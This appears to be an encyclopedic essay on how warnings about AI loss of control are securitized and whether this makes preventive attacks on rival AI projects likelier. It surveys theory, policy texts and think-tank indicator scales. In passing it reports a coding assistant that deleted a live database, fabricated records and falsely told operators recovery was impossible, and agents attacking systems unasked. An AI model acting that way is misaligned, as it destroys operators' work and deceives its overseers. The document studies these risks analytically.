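# Securitization of AI loss-of-control risk and its effect on preventive attack doctrines

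## What securitization, loss of control and preventive attack mean

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. The term comes from international relations, where scholars have applied it to migration, disease, climate change, terrorism and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Officials, scientists and company leaders have warned that advanced AI could escape human control and that humanity might not survive. A government that accepts the warning may fund research or pass laws. It may also decide that a rival state's AI project is too dangerous to continue, and sabotage or bomb it before the danger arrives. Whether warnings about AI make such a preventive attack more likely depends on how audiences respond to them, which is a subject of securitization theory.

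### The model and its five parts

The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver set out the idea of securitization in the late 1980s. Most later work starts from the version that he, Buzan and de Wilde gave in *Security* (1998). Other scholars call these three and their collaborators the Copenhagen School.

Their model has five parts: a securitizing actor, a referent object, an existential threat, an audience and extraordinary measures. The actor, usually someone in authority, claims that the referent object's survival is in danger. The object may be a nation or, in some cases, humanity as a whole (scholars then speak of macrosecuritization). The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs. If they accept the claim, the actor has more freedom to take extraordinary measures, which people would not accept in ordinary times and which range from secrecy and emergency powers to the use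 of force. The claim is called a securitizing move, and it becomes securitization only when the audience accepts it.

Tony Blair's case for invading Iraq in 2003 illustrates these parts. Blair, then Britain's prime minister, was the actor. The referent object was Britain and its allies, the threat was the weapons of mass destruction that Blair said Saddam Hussein possessed, and the extraordinary measure was an invasion. The audience is less clear-cut because there were two, the public and Parliament. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, cite Paul Roe's finding that Blair failed to win the public's moral support but obtained Parliament's formal agreement. Parliament's agreement was enough to go to war. The threat was "existential" only in a loose sense, since hardly anyone thought Iraq could destroy Britain.

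Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, proposes that in a liberal democracy the term "extraordinary" should cover new laws or emergency powers that are permissible only because of the threat, and also the use of existing security agencies on problems they have not handled before. An emergency statute that let officials inspect AI laboratories could qualify, and so would an air strike on a foreign data center. Knowing that a country has securitized AI is therefore little help in predicting how violent its response will be.

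### A true warning can still be a securitizing move

Wæver took the mechanism from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences do things as well as describe them. Saying "I promise", for example, makes a promise. Austin held that such an utterance is neither true nor false, but succeeds or fails depending on whether the right conditions hold. Wæver applied this idea to the word "security". An official who says it claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block some development.

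Stritzel (2007) explains in *Towards a Theory of Securitization* that the theory moves the analyst's attention from whether a threat claim is true to what happens because someone makes it. The Copenhagen School lists conditions that help a claim succeed, and accuracy is not one of them. The speaker has to follow the grammar of security, with its talk of survival, priority and urgency. The speaker's authority also matters, as do features of the alleged threat that people already associate with danger.

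Calling a warning a securitizing move is not a criticism of it. A health minister who announces a deadly epidemic and asks for quarantine powers is making such a move, and may be entirely right. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) argue in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that successfully portraying something as a threat to the state shows only that the portrayal persuaded people. Floyd goes further, defending extraordinary measures as at least sometimes morally permissible in the *Symposium introduction* to her book on securitization. In *When is securitization morally required*, she argues that they become obligatory only once less harmful options have been tried and have demonstrably failed. Securitization theory itself provides no way to tell a sound warning from a false one. Whether AI might escape control is a question for computer scientists, and scholars of securitization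 can study the effects of the warning without answering it.

Members of the Copenhagen School were nonetheless wary of security language, because it can bring excessive and escalating responses outside the constraints of law. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, illustrates this worry with the security dilemma. When one state acts to make itself safer, other states cannot tell whether its purpose is defensive, so they take their own precautions and everyone ends up less secure. Wæver was therefore interested in the reverse process, desecuritization, which moves an issue out of emergency treatment and back into normal politics. This can happen because a rivalry settles into stable terms, as it did for a time during the Cold War détente, or because the parties resolve the underlying dispute. Sometimes a newer alarm displaces the old one. A desecuritized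 issue can still be considered dangerous. Governments, for example, treat aircraft safety as a matter of life and death but leave it to regulators.

### Speech, acceptance or routine

Scholars disagree about what turns an issue into a security issue, and the answer determines what would count as evidence that AI has become one. Suppose a president declares in a speech that a foreign laboratory is about to build a machine that could end humanity.

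On the strictest reading of Wæver's early work, speaking is itself the act of securitization. Its performative force creates a new situation and even gives the speaker authority. An analyst who holds this view mainly examines the text for the language of survival and urgency. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde never quite committed to this view. Stritzel finds that a single page of their 1998 book describes securitization both as building a shared understanding and as an utterance that is itself the act. Floyd finds a similar inconsistency about emergency measures. One passage makes them a component of securitization, while another requires only that the threat be argued with enough resonance to make them legitimate.

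Thierry Balzacq and Stritzel emphasize the audience and its circumstances. Stritzel argues that a threat claim succeeds when it fits what people already believe and the speaker is in a position to shape belief. His example is organized crime in the United States. The Federal Bureau of Narcotics used its control of information to promote the threat from the background, and it could draw on an image of the mafia that Hollywood had already made familiar. For the imaginary president, the evidence of whether the claim succeeded would be votes, opinion polls, statements by allies and changes of policy.

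Such evidence is hard to interpret. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka complain that nobody has specified how much resonance is enough, and that different audiences (popular, elite, technocratic, scientific) can respond differently to the same claim. They advise looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose assent empowers someone to act. This advice is useful for AI because a war normally needs a legislature or at least a tolerant public, whereas covert sabotage may need only a head of government and a few officials. Polls showing that voters are calm about AI would therefore be weak evidence against an attack.

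Didier Bigo and others locate security in the daily work of professionals such as police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran, Bigo and colleagues, 2010) argues that speeches alone cannot explain how security operates. Routines, technologies and competition between agencies matter as much, and security measures often arrive without any talk of emergency. Tugba Basaran's own research traces the waiting zones that hold people inside airports to ordinary laws. An analyst who takes this approach could ignore the president's speech and look for an intelligence agency that had begun to track foreign data centers the way it tracks missile sites, with a dedicated budget line and database.

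Under Floyd's stricter test, securitization succeeds when an actor identifies a threat, that actor or someone under the actor's instructions then changes behavior, and the actor justifies the change by pointing to the same threat. She does not require an approving audience or an existential threat, arguing that scholars stipulated both requirements. She also reserves the term "securitizing move" for people who can act on the threat or order others to. When scientists and campaigners sound an alarm, she calls it a "securitizing request". Most writers use "move" for both, but the distinction is useful here because many of the people who warn about AI command no police or soldiers.

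Floyd's test is probably the most useful for studying preventive attack, because it requires both an act and a stated reason for it. She objects to a rival definition on the grounds that a government might have adopted the new policy anyway, but the same objection applies to her own test. A government that wanted to cripple a competitor for commercial or military reasons could cite the danger of runaway AI and pass the test. Floyd partly concedes this by accepting that insincere actors securitize too. A stated justification shows that the warning was useful to the attacker, but showing that it caused the attack requires further evidence, such as records of what officials believed beforehand.

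### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Definitions share little beyond that. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reviewed definitions from laws, laboratories and scientific statements, and found that they differ on how capable the system must be and whether people could ever regain control. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of priorities for safety research, limits the term to cases with "no clear path to regaining control". A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a far broader definition, which would cover a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

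Stix and colleagues respond by grading cases on severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The mildest grade, deviation, causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. An example would be a software agent that keeps deleting a company's files until an engineer cuts off its access. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the defining example. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that these boundaries are rough, and they leave human disempowerment out of the scheme because it is too uncertain.

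An official who hears "loss of control" may picture extinction when the incident is a deviation. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will encourage false alarms, which will then lead people to dismiss real ones. In decisions about using force, a false alarm is more dangerous than a dismissed real one.

Loss of control may result from misalignment, a mismatch between what the system pursues and what its makers or users intend, or from a malfunction. In both cases nobody wants the outcome. This distinguishes loss of control from misuse, in which a person uses a system that works as directed to do harm, such as designing a pathogen, and from a rival's deliberate use of AI, in which a state controls a powerful system and uses it against its enemies.

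The same foreign laboratory can raise fears of deliberate use and of lost control. A government that fears deliberate use expects its rival to control the AI system, while one that fears loss of control expects the rival to fail. If the rival failed, its own citizens would be among the victims, so its leaders would have their own reasons to be careful. Floyd distinguishes threats that somebody intends from threats that people cause without intending them, such as climate change. Loss of control is a threat of the second kind. But a speaker who adds that the runaway system will come from Beijing or California has named an adversary, and the promise of protection also becomes a warning to that adversary.

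### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A pre-emptive attack uses force against an attack that the striking side believes is about to happen, as when enemy troops have massed at the border. A preventive attack uses force to stop a danger that the striking side expects to grow later, when the other side is not about to attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a standard example of prevention, because the reactor was not yet running and Israel feared the bomb it might help to produce years later. Sabotage, which is covert or overt disruption by cyber or physical means short of open war, can serve the same preventive purpose while drawing less attention.

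Loss of control is hard to fit into the distinction between preventive and pre-emptive attack. Suppose a government believes that a rival's laboratory will, within a week, switch on a system that nobody can stop. The danger is close, but the laboratory does not intend an attack, so a strike against it would still be preventive on the definitions above. The government would have a strong incentive to call the strike pre-emptive, since a strike against an imminent attack is much easier to defend in public. It would then be using "imminent" to describe an accident rather than an attack.

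### From warning to attack

Warnings about AI could raise the danger of war only through a sequence of five steps, any of which could fail.

1. **Warning.** Someone with standing says that AI could escape control and threaten survival. The warning may go unheard, or it may describe a risk to be regulated and name no enemy.
2. **Acceptance.** The audience that matters believes the warning enough to permit unusual steps. It may shrug instead, or trust the speaker less than the laboratories.
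3. **Doctrine.** Officials turn the accepted threat into a policy on when to use sabotage or force. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal under which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, is a doctrine of this sort. Officials may prefer inspections, treaties or product standards.
4. **Incentive.** The doctrine changes what leaders on each side expect to gain by striking, hiding or waiting. It could make a strike more attractive, but it could also deter the project that would have provoked one.
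5. **Attack.** A government gives the order. It may hold back even with a doctrine and a motive, because it cannot find the target or because it fears retaliation.

Securitization theory offers least help in explaining the step from acceptance to doctrine. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) makes this criticism and then examines how governments have acted on their alarm about AI. It maps which words cluster together in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. All three sets of texts discuss safety and risk, but the European texts link these words to conformity assessments and certification, the American ones to sector-by-sector risk management, and the Chinese ones to social stability and the control of generated content. The study shows that governments can treat AI as a security matter and respond with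 administrative measures. It does not rule out a doctrine of sabotage, because word patterns in published policy cannot reveal secret military planning.

An attack can also happen without some of these links. States bombed one another's weapons programs long before runaway AI was a concern, and a government might strike a rival's data centers purely to keep a military lead. The effect of the warnings is therefore how much they change the chance of an attack. The warnings could lower that chance by persuading rivals that they face a common danger and should slow down together.

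## Who has called loss of control a threat to survival, and in what terms

Public warnings about loss of control became more common in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. That spring the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter whose signers called for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems and asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". In May scientists and public figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase to the European Parliament that September, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in a sceptical review of the literature.

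The extinction statement's referent object is humanity and the danger is extinction, but the signers request only "priority", which could mean a research budget, a treaty or something harsher. They blame nobody and could not order anyone to act, so Floyd would call the statement a securitizing request. Von der Leyen did have power, and the Commission used it mildly when it appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist prominent among those giving such warnings, to chair a working group on a code of practice for general-purpose AI in October 2024.

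The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced longer statements at Oxford in 2023 and at Beijing and Venice in 2024. The Beijing participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and added that technical research and prudent international governance could mitigate most of the danger. Their warning is about as severe as the extinction statement, but it includes a remedy that requires the rival powers to work together.

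### Company staff and executives in 2026

By 2026 many of the people giving the warnings worked at AI companies, and their request was more specific. In July more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Some signers went further. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and concludes, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Securitization theorists look for this kind of survival language, but Gao uses it to call for cooperation between competitors. His colleague Alex Zhao is reminded of the Manhattan Project and sees the rivalry as part of the danger, fearing that governments afraid of falling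 behind will tolerate catastrophic risks.

More senior people made similar requests. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped for voluntary slowdowns and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

The fullest statements come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars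 of damage. The damage could keep growing after that. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the near-term forecast is a bounded loss of control, well short of extinction. Amodei proposes outside evaluators working inside the companies, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Urgency is another element of the grammar of security. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei conveys it by likening political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest.

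Amodei (2026) puts more weight on the threat from a rival state in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his essay of 30 November. He rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors without restraint), and a managed pace for the whole frontier. He also supports export controls on China and praises the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing to report AI incidents.

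These are regulatory and diplomatic measures, and Amodei does not suggest force. But he tells readers both that uncontrolled AI could be catastrophic and that a particular kind of government must not develop advanced AI first. He presents the authoritarian state as the reason for not stopping development rather than as the likely source of a runaway system, though a less careful speaker could easily merge the two.

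### Official wording in Washington, London and Beijing

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration evidently adopted the vocabulary of superintelligence without the sense of emergency that usually goes with it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists voluntary corporate governance commitments, including internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

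Britain's best-known official wording dates from 2023, when it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments there, including those of the United States and China, agreed a declaration on the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional. "Catastrophic" is weaker than "existential", and Britain, the United States and China could all accept it despite varying degrees of rivalry.

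The strongest recent language came from China. In November 2026, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's standing adds weight to the claim, but an essay in a party journal is not government policy, much less military policy.

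### Threat-based and risk-based framing

People who agree that AI might kill everyone can still frame the danger in ways that lead to very different policies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish between threat-based and risk-based framing, following research on climate policy.

A speaker who uses threat-based framing describes direct harm to something valued, often by an enemy, and calls for a defence. This framing can justify secrecy and action without the usual constraints. A speaker who uses risk-based framing describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions, such as safety margins and better oversight. Both differ from ordinary politics, in which people weigh the issue against other goods and compromise.

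An official could say of a large data center in a rival country that the rival is building a machine that will destroy us. This framing is threat-based and points toward stopping the rival. The official could instead say that nobody anywhere inspects training runs of that size and that one may go badly wrong. The possible outcome is no less serious in this second framing, but it also applies to data centers at home.

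Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for these patterns in 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labeled passages with 30 codes, drawing the first from securitization theory and adding others after an initial reading. They then counted how often each code occurred and which ones occurred together. The most common code was "security" with 1,367 instances, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had only 383 and "adversary" 255.

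The sharpest contrast is between two official documents. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings and "regulation" 3.34%. The report also contained 696 references to China. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" made up 1.60% of codings and "regulation" 20.32%. The share for "militarization" was higher still, at 43.7%, in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service.

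Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the gap mainly to institutions, since a national security commission will naturally write about national security. They had too few documents to decide whether the party in power also explained it. Most of the threat-based texts came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but one of Trump's orders was closer to the risk-based pattern. Two of the 25 texts fitted neither pattern. One was a 2024 State Department statement on AI with no enemy, no military language and nothing identifiable to protect.

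The counts of codes that occurred together are more relevant to preventive attack than the percentages:

| Code | with "risk" | with "threat" | with "catastrophic" | with "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

The label "catastrophic" appeared with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization", while "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. If this pattern held generally, warnings about loss of control would mostly lead to demands for regulation, and older worries about China would lead to demands for military measures. But the counts are small, the texts run only to 2024, and the label "control" is broad and may not refer to control over an AI system.

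Scientists and technical experts usually treated humanity as the referent object. An exception was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, whose 2024 essay described the United States and the "free world" as under threat from China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the International Dialogues as risk-based and the Center for AI Safety's statement as threat-based. The second classification is doubtful. They base it on the statement's use of the word "extinction", its urgency and its comparison with nuclear war, but elsewhere they treat a clear antagonist as a mark of threat-based framing, and the statement has none. The statement also mentions pandemics, which governments mostly handle through public health agencies.

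### One word, three meanings

Guo and Zhang used a more mechanical method for their comparison of European, American and Chinese policy texts. A program moved a window of 15 words through each set of documents and recorded which terms appeared inside it together. They then scored each pair with normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] ÷ [ −ln p(x, y) ]

Here p(x) is the share of windows containing word x, and p(x, y) is the share containing both x and y. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means neither ever appears without the other.

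The term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American ones (0.383) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.242). The Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so a Chinese official can use it to discuss both faulty software and national defence. Guo and Zhang base their contrast between European certification, American sector-by-sector management and Chinese control of content on a second measure, how well each term was connected to other well-connected terms. They conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under one name, and that talks that assume a shared meaning of "AI safety" will run into difficulty.

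Some of this evidence is weak. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows of the American texts, 14 of them shared with "safety". Because a single use of a word can fall inside 15 successive windows, the main American finding may come from one sentence. The American documents also include Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The European association between "health" and "safety" is solid, with "health" appearing in 975 windows and "safety" in 715 of those. The broad contrast between European certification and Chinese concern with stability is easier to believe, since it matches the laws themselves.

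Neither study can show whether an audience accepted the claim that AI threatens survival. An article against calling AI an existential threat can add to a tally of "threat" just as a sincere warning does. Length also distorts the tally, since a long report yields hundreds of codings, while the extinction statement, which politicians have repeated for years, is one sentence. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts record how governments intend to govern, which may differ from what they do.

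Whether listeners accepted these warnings has to be judged by what they did. Other major developers supported Amodei's September appeal, but White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found policymakers around the world divided. By December, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Both reports concern regulation, and someone could reject Amodei's bill because it would burden American companies but still believe that a Chinese system might escape control. The few officials who could approve covert sabotage do not publish their reactions.

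### From alarm to checklist

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a way for security professionals to turn warnings about loss of control into routine work without settling how likely the danger is. Kelly had worked at the FBI and on the staff of the National Security Council. They propose using "indications and warning", a method American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to spot missile launches and troop movements in advance.

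An indicator is something to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it has happened. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven indicators:

- scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its operators do not share;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or operators;
- deception;
- self-preserving behavior, such as avoiding shutdown;
- unauthorized acquisition of resources;
- goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal but performs well until conditions change;
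- drift, the gradual loss of safe behavior after release.

A scale from 0 to 5 summarizes what observers have found. At Level 1, the behaviors appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems in use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several such systems. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have failed and the harm is large. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applies now.

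The definition of Level 4 does not make clear whether all its conditions must hold at once. One of their examples is a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operators that they could not restore the data. They link this case, and a similar one, to deception, self-preservation and scheming. Because that gives the case three indicators, along with concealment and measurable harm, an analyst might assign it to Level 4 even though it was a quickly contained accident. The ambiguity could be serious in an office where each level triggers a prepared response.

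Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a five percent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a priority for national, human and economic security. They do not offer five percent as an estimate, and they concede that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. Their argument is a reasonable case for paying attention, but it cannot show which measures are proportionate, because the same five percent could be used to support a monitoring budget or an air strike. They recommend continuous monitoring of released systems. Their scale includes a threshold beyond which nobody can restore a system to safety "without destructive measures", but they do not say who would take those measures or what should happen if the system belonged to another country.

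An agency that adopts such a scale has the kind of routine that Bigo and Balzacq describe, with responses officials agreed on beforehand. But the scale is hard to apply to a rival's laboratory. Cold War analysts could count missiles from outside, whereas most of the signs on this list, such as missing records of a model's reasoning or unlogged changes to the model, are visible only to the people running the system. A foreign intelligence service would have to guess or steal the data, and it might fall back on what it can see, such as the size of the building and its power supply. From these it could estimate how capable the project may be, but it would learn almost nothing about whether anyone is losing control of it.

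### The sceptics

Critics object that the story of runaway AI is itself a political tool. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as an existential risk, selected from 233 search results in two academic databases. Many of the papers treated AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable share defined dangerous AI by consciousness or sentience without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Probability estimates were common, and Bareis and colleagues think these make speculation look more precise than it is. Almost none of the papers considered the chips, money and politics on which AI depends. One exception was a paper in which the philosopher David Thorstad argued that runaway growth in machine intelligence would meet physical limits and diminishing returns from research.

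Their political charge is that powerful companies use the story to raise their own value and attract attention, while regulators neglect present harms such as concentrated corporate power. They call most of these futures "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems that would be nice to have compared with the actual ones. They also fear that people could appropriate the cause for their own economic or political aims.

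The review covers the rhetoric better than the danger. Bareis and colleagues searched the databases in September 2024, before AI agents had broken into real companies' systems during tests. They also excluded the laboratory reports and online papers in which much of the technical work appears, and they acknowledge that their databases do not include every scientific view. Their political history is also weak where it credits the investor Marc Andreessen, among others, with helping to bring existential risk to the center of US policymaking, since Andreessen has publicly mocked the idea that AI will kill everyone.

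The main reply is that a claim's political usefulness does not settle whether it is true. A drug company profits when people fear a disease, for example, but the disease may still be real. Amodei has an interest in how people regard AI, and rules that suit Anthropic could hurt its competitors. But he is also asking for limits on his own products, and Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed a training run. The evidence on whether a system can escape control comes from experiments and incidents, not from the speaker's motives. The sceptics also have a political purpose, since they want regulators to focus on other issues.

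The charge that warnings about loss of control serve political ends still matters for the question of war, because a government could insincerely cite runaway AI as a reason to attack. Proof that the danger was real would probably make this excuse more convincing, because independent scientists would be saying much the same thing.

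## Whether humanity or the nation is said to be in danger

A government that cites runaway AI as a reason to attack has to say whether it is protecting humanity or its own citizens. Scientists usually warn of a danger to humanity, but it is easier for a government to claim that it is protecting its citizens, because humanity has no cabinet, army or budget. Anyone who speaks for humanity must persuade national officials, whose job is to protect one country.

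Suppose a scientist tells a defence ministry that a badly designed AI system could kill everyone on Earth. The minister passes the warning to the staff who deal with foreign threats, and they ask which foreign state might build such a system. Someone adds that the rival might keep control of it and use it. When the cabinet meets, it discusses the rival's AI program as a foreign threat, although nobody has disputed the scientist's warning about a danger to everyone.

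### Securitization above the level of the state

In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver asked whether more securitization was happening above the level of the state than the Copenhagen School's theory had allowed. The school had concentrated on what it calls the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat each other as friends or enemies. It expected most securitization to happen there, since such groups can easily present one another as threats, while a speaker who says that the whole world is in danger has trouble finding an audience. Macrosecuritization is securitization on this larger scale, in which many smaller dangers are understood in relation to one central danger.

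A macrosecuritization can have a referent object other than humanity. During the Cold War, each side claimed to be defending a whole way of life and named the other as the threat. A warning about loss of control can instead cover everyone and accuse no state, which may also weaken it politically. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that nations last longer as referent objects than humanity does because a nation has a clearer outsider to define itself against.

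Futerman (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, gives an example of how much a hostile outsider matters. If a country builds a coal plant near a border and the smoke kills ten of its neighbor's citizens every year, hardly anyone would expect the neighbor to bomb the plant. If the same country fires a missile that kills five people, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility. An AI project that might escape control resembles the coal plant, since nobody there intends the harm. Leaders who wanted support for a preventive attack would have to present the project as a hostile act, like the missile.

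### Sears on why great powers fail to act

Nathan Sears, a University of Toronto political scientist who completed his doctoral thesis in 2023, tried to explain why states often do little about dangers to the entire species. He defined macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to authority warns of a threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce the danger. He argued that the great powers have to agree, and that they fail to when leaders put national power and security first. In each case, the view that everybody must accept restraint to survive competes with the view that the nation must stay ahead of its enemies.

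Sears examined ten cases: the international control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity. According to Futerman's summary, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter were at least partial successes. That leaves six failures, although it was too early in 2023 to judge AI.

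The pattern is suggestive, but there are only ten cases and they overlap, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. It is also hard to tell whether the language is a cause or a symptom. Two governments that already distrust each other will probably talk about national survival and fail to cooperate, and in that case changing the language would achieve little.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer a rival explanation, in which a warning can fail without anyone invoking an enemy. They studied the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992, and found that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as a lasting condition of life.

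### Atomic energy after 1945

The attempt to put atomic energy under international control is the clearest example of a warning about danger to humanity losing out to one about danger to the nation. After Hiroshima, many leading scientists and a fair number of politicians argued that no country could safely be left to build atomic weapons, and some called for world government. In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to work out how to eliminate these weapons.

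That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, opened by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," a sentence that *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) uses as its epigraph. Baruch proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic activities everywhere and send inspectors into every country. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no great power could veto its own.

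The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with the bombs destroyed first and controls afterwards. Each position was reasonable for a government concerned with its own safety. The United States would not disarm on a promise, and the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors and renounce the bomb while its rival still had it. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which meant the plan had no real chance of being adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

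Sears argues that the great powers decided losing an arms race was a worse threat than the weapons themselves. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work and uses the case to warn how dangerous technologies become permanent. Its author's online summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, says that President Truman was only half persuaded by the case for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity. By the time most accepted that it did, armies and alliances depended on it and getting rid of it had become very hard.

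Futerman thinks AI might be easier to control than the bomb, because nobody yet has a superintelligence to give up, and the American monopoly was one of the main obstacles to controlling the bomb in 1946. But the history of the bomb also suggests that governments are hardest to convince before the technology exists.

Baruch's plan also shows that a proposal made for humanity's sake can rely on force. Its punishments were meant to stop any state from secretly building a bomb, and nobody could have enforced them against the Soviet Union without risking war. Futerman, who prefers a moratorium on the most advanced AI, similarly suggests that mutual surveillance and "an implicit threat of force" could make such an agreement last.

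### The dispute over "Situational Awareness"

In his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research and urges the United States to run the work as a secure government program, which he calls "the Project". Futerman considers the essay an example of the national story that Sears blamed for earlier failures. He counts 31 uses of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity, while three describe a race with China.

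Word counts are crude, but Futerman has better evidence in the scenario that Aschenbrenner says most keeps him awake. In it, China or another adversary steals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of an automated AI researcher just before AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Aschenbrenner mostly fears who would have the system, whereas a scientist worried about loss of control would fear what it might do no matter who had it.

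Futerman also argues that the essay helps create the rivalry Aschenbrenner claims to observe. The Project would be so expensive and secretive that only a national emergency could justify it, so a writer who calls it inevitable is in effect campaigning for it. Once leaders believe that supremacy in AI is necessary for survival, they will race even if no one is racing them. Futerman points to the Cold War "missile gap", a Soviet lead that American officials feared but that did not exist, and to the Manhattan Project, which continued after the German bomb effort had failed. He therefore doubts Aschenbrenner's assurance that a country with a comfortable lead would use it to slow down and work on safety.

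Aschenbrenner also sees a danger of war. He believes that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive advantage even over states with nuclear weapons. If other nuclear powers come to believe this too, they would have a reason to strike before the Project succeeds, even if they were certain that the Americans could control the system.

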